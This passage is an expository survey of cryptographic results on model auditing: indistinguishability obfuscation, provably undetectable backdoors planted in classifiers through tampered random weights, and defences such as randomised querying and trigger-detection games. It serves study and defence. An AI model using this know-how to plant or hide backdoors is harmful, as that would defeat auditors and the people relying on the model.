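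The coin-flip program in the first section had a password in an unused line, where anyone with the code could read it. After indistinguishability obfuscation, the code no longer reveals the password, because versions of the program with different passwords of equal length behave identically. So information that is privileged in principle can be practically impossible to recover from the code.

An obfuscated language model would compute the same next-token probabilities as the original, but someone holding it would not find the familiar layers of activations to probe. How much of the activations' information they could still recover would depend on how much of it an equivalent program of similar size could hide.

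The guarantee covers only programs that behave identically. Two networks trained on different photographs almost always differ slightly in their outputs, so obfuscation is not guaranteed to hide which photographs were used in training. A membership attack that needs only the denoiser's outputs would still work. The guarantee also doesn't cover the two RSA circuits from the section on samplers, because they turn the same random bits into different outputs.

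### From standard assumptions to fifty gigabytes

Indistinguishability obfuscation had no mathematical candidate until 2013, and attacks broke many of the proposals that followed. The practical obfuscation methods programmers use have done no better. Jain and colleagues mention a 2021 contest for such methods in which participants broke all 97 entries before it ended.

That same year, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai) gave a construction that is secure if four older problems are sufficiently hard. The first two are learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind the pancakes, and learning parity with noise, a variant in which most of the equations are exact but a few contain arbitrary errors. The third is breaking a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. The fourth concerns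 elliptic curves.

Cryptographers had studied all four assumptions for other purposes, so this result persuaded many of them that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. By their 2022 survey, Jain and colleagues no longer needed LWE. But a large quantum computer could break the construction by solving the elliptic-curve problem.

Obfuscation is also extremely slow. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that their design makes one slow step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. They still describe obfuscation as far from practical, and their design relies on a new assumption about lattices. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* (2026) reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, called the running times "literally galactic"; with cautious settings, they can exceed the lifetime of the universe.

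Experiments with iO have so far used tiny programs, and nobody is about to obfuscate a language model with it. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO* describes work by Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, in which obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit takes four input bits, a table of 16 rows can describe its entire behaviour. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists 64 bits or more as a goal.

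### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. By planting a backdoor, the company could sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but this is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because those records almost never include forms altered this way.

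Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee for the dishonest company. One uses digital signatures and applies to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This holds even for someone who has the weights, although they might notice extra machinery in the classifier and so learn that something is wrong without learning what the machinery does.

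The other guarantee applies even when an auditor has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. If the lattice problems behind the pancakes are as hard as cryptographers believe, no polynomial-time test can tell whether the classifier has a backdoor noticeably better than guessing.

The theorem covers a narrow class of models, those with one hidden layer that use random Fourier features. This method draws the hidden layer's weights at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights. The dishonest company runs exactly this algorithm on exactly the data the client specified, and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for another type of network with one random hidden layer. That version relies on the difficulty of detecting a direction that involves only a few coordinates and in which data vary slightly more than they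 should.

Those random numbers are the connection to the pancakes. In a network without a backdoor, each hidden unit's weights are drawn from a Gaussian. In a backdoored network, they are drawn from a close relative of the Gaussian pancakes, and the secret direction is the key. An auditor who has all the weights of a network with 10,000 hidden units has 10,000 samples from whichever distribution was used. Song's test exposed such a direction by using the distribution's score, but the weights don't provide the score of the distribution they came from, so white-box access to the model gives only sample access to the process that produced its weights.

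As with the pancakes, enough hidden units determine the secret direction, but nobody can extract it from them in a feasible time.

The theorem describes what happens as dimensions grow, and its guarantee that the backdoor is undetectable is weaker at small sizes. The altered inputs differ from the originals in about d^ε of their d entries, and the company can choose a small ε to make the changes inconspicuous. But the underlying lattice problem then also has only about d^ε dimensions. For a 784-pixel image and ε = 1/2, that is 28 dimensions, and lattice problems of that size are easy. The backdoor might still be hard to find, because the auditor does not know which 28 pixels matter, but the proof would not guarantee it.

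An undetectable backdoor also makes it harder to certify that a classifier is robust, meaning that slight changes to an input never change its answer. Suppose an honest training method always produced robust classifiers. No efficient test could distinguish a backdoored copy from an honest classifier, although a slight change to any input could alter the copy's answer. A sound certification procedure would have to reject the copy, and would therefore also reject nearly all the honest classifiers.

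Kalavasis and colleagues later used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to neural networks in general, including language models, assuming that honest developers obfuscate their models too. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover pretrained image classifiers, but they prove that a backdoored classifier is indistinguishable from a copy of the clean one with noise added to its weights, rather than from the clean one itself. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the 2022 construction with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests detected no difference, but these tests do not check the lattice assumption.

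### Checking the training instead of the model

Since the company tampers only with random numbers, the bank could supply them itself, or the two could generate them jointly using a protocol that neither can rig. The company would then have to prove that it had used those numbers and had otherwise followed the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take considerably more work than the training. They also suit only clients who can specify the algorithm, which a client who is paying for the company's expertise generally can't do.

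The bank could also make many copies of each application, add random noise to each copy, and average the classifier's answers. This neutralises any backdoor whose alterations are much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and the bank has to guess how large the alterations might be.

Using the backdoor is risky for the company. In the version that is undetectable from the weights, anyone who sees one altered input beside its original can work out the key. Someone with a record of how people use the model might therefore find a backdoor that they couldn't find by inspecting the weights.

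### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. Their method queries the model on random-looking inputs and uses the outputs to compute the answer for the input of interest, without ever querying the model on that input.

For example, suppose the correct answer to an input (x₁, x₂) is the remainder of 3x₁ + 5x₂ after division by 101. The client knows that the rule has this linear form but doesn't know the coefficients 3 and 5. The client has a model that is right on 99% of inputs but may have been built to fail on particular ones, and wants the answer for (10, 20).

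The client draws a random pair, say (77, 4), and asks the model about that pair and about its sum with (10, 20), which is (87, 24). If both replies are correct, they are 49 and 78. Because the rule is linear, the difference, 29, is the answer for (10, 20). Direct calculation confirms this, since 3 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 130, which leaves remainder 29.

Each of the two questions, taken alone, is a uniformly random input. The model therefore has only a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, whichever inputs its maker targeted, and both replies are right at least 98% of the time. Taking the most common answer from 15 such pairs cuts the chance of error to below one in a billion. If a customer submits an altered input, the client gets the correct answer for that input too.

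This protection comes from the structure of the correct answers, which the model's maker does not control. The method needs only query access to remove the backdoor, which cannot be detected even with the weights.

The 2024 results apply when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function dominated by a few frequencies. Nobody has shown that the right labels for photographs or decisions about loans have such a form. If the correct rule is that simple, a client with enough data might prefer to fit it directly instead of repairing someone else's model.

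### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu asked in 2024 which classes of functions can be defended against backdoors. They describe a game in which an attacker starts with a function f from a known class. A random input is then chosen as the trigger, and the attacker must produce a function f* from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on only a tiny share of inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

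The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an input that the defender could learn nothing about from the function's behaviour on other inputs.

If the class of functions is easy to learn from examples, defence is easy too. The defender can run the suspect function on 1,000 random inputs and train a new function on the results. If f* differs from f on at most one input in a million, there is at least a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 answers was altered. The new function is then no more likely to be wrong at the trigger than at any other random input. If it is wrong on 1% of inputs, it will disagree with f* at the trigger about 99% of the time and expose the alteration. On an ordinary input, it will raise a false alarm about 1% of the time. This defence requires only query access.

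Reading a model's code can make it easier to defend against backdoors. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input until it reaches an answer. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn moderately large trees from random examples, but a defender who can read the tree can defend it by counting the questions it asks.

Take a tree with 1,000 possible end points, and suppose all inputs are equally likely. An end point k questions deep receives one input in 2ᵏ, so fewer than one input in 1,000 passes through 20 questions or more. The trigger therefore almost always reaches an end point of the original tree within 19 questions. If the same were true of the altered tree, the two trees would give different outputs on every input that matched the trigger on those 38 questions or fewer, which is at least one input in 2³⁸, or about 270 billion. So if the attacker may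 change the output on at most one input in a trillion, the trigger has to pass through at least 20 questions in the altered tree. Flagging every input that passes through 20 questions or more in that tree catches the trigger at least 99.9% of the time.

Even here, white-box access is convenient but not necessary. Kushilevitz and Mansour showed in 1991 how to learn such trees efficiently by choosing the inputs, so a patient defender could use queries instead.

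Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. With unlimited computation, defence succeeds roughly when the share of altered inputs is well below one divided by the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. It is not known whether networks trained in practice are more like decision trees or arbitrary circuits.

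### What carries over to ordinary training

All these secrets require someone who knows the secret and deliberately builds it in. A developer who draws random numbers honestly has no key, and the probability of drawing pancake-like weights by accident is negligible. The backdoor theorems therefore give no reason to expect that an ordinary model's knowledge can't be recovered from its weights. They also don't show that a backdoored model hides anything else. An auditor could still look for its training examples, or probe it for facts, as successfully as with the clean model.

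The theorems also do not explain why white-box tools failed on some of the secret-keeping language models in the previous section, so better tools might succeed on those models.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model is readable, either. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs", and no theorem shows that trained networks are an exception. A network may also have rare behaviour that nobody planned, like the first section's example of an odd reply to a meaningless thirty-letter string. Determining whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is the satisfiability problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm. An auditor may therefore fail to find even an accidental fault.

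The theorems matter most for how much to trust a clean audit. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 1% chance that a supplier has planted a backdoor. If the backdoor would be a crude one that inspection detects nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 0.1%, but if it would be undetectable, the probability stays at practically 1%. The value of the inspection therefore depends on what the supplier is able and willing to do, which the auditor has to judge from other evidence, such as training records.

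The results also apply only partly to generative models. The white-box theorem of 2022 covers binary classifiers. A language model is in effect a classifier that chooses the next token, and someone who controls part of its prompt could supply an altered input. But all of a language model's layers are trained, so a proof about random, fixed hidden weights does not apply. The extension that does cover language models needs obfuscation that nobody can run at that scale. An image generator that takes no prompt has only random noise as input, so someone could exploit a backdoor only by controlling that noise. A user who runs the model on a private machine can prevent this.
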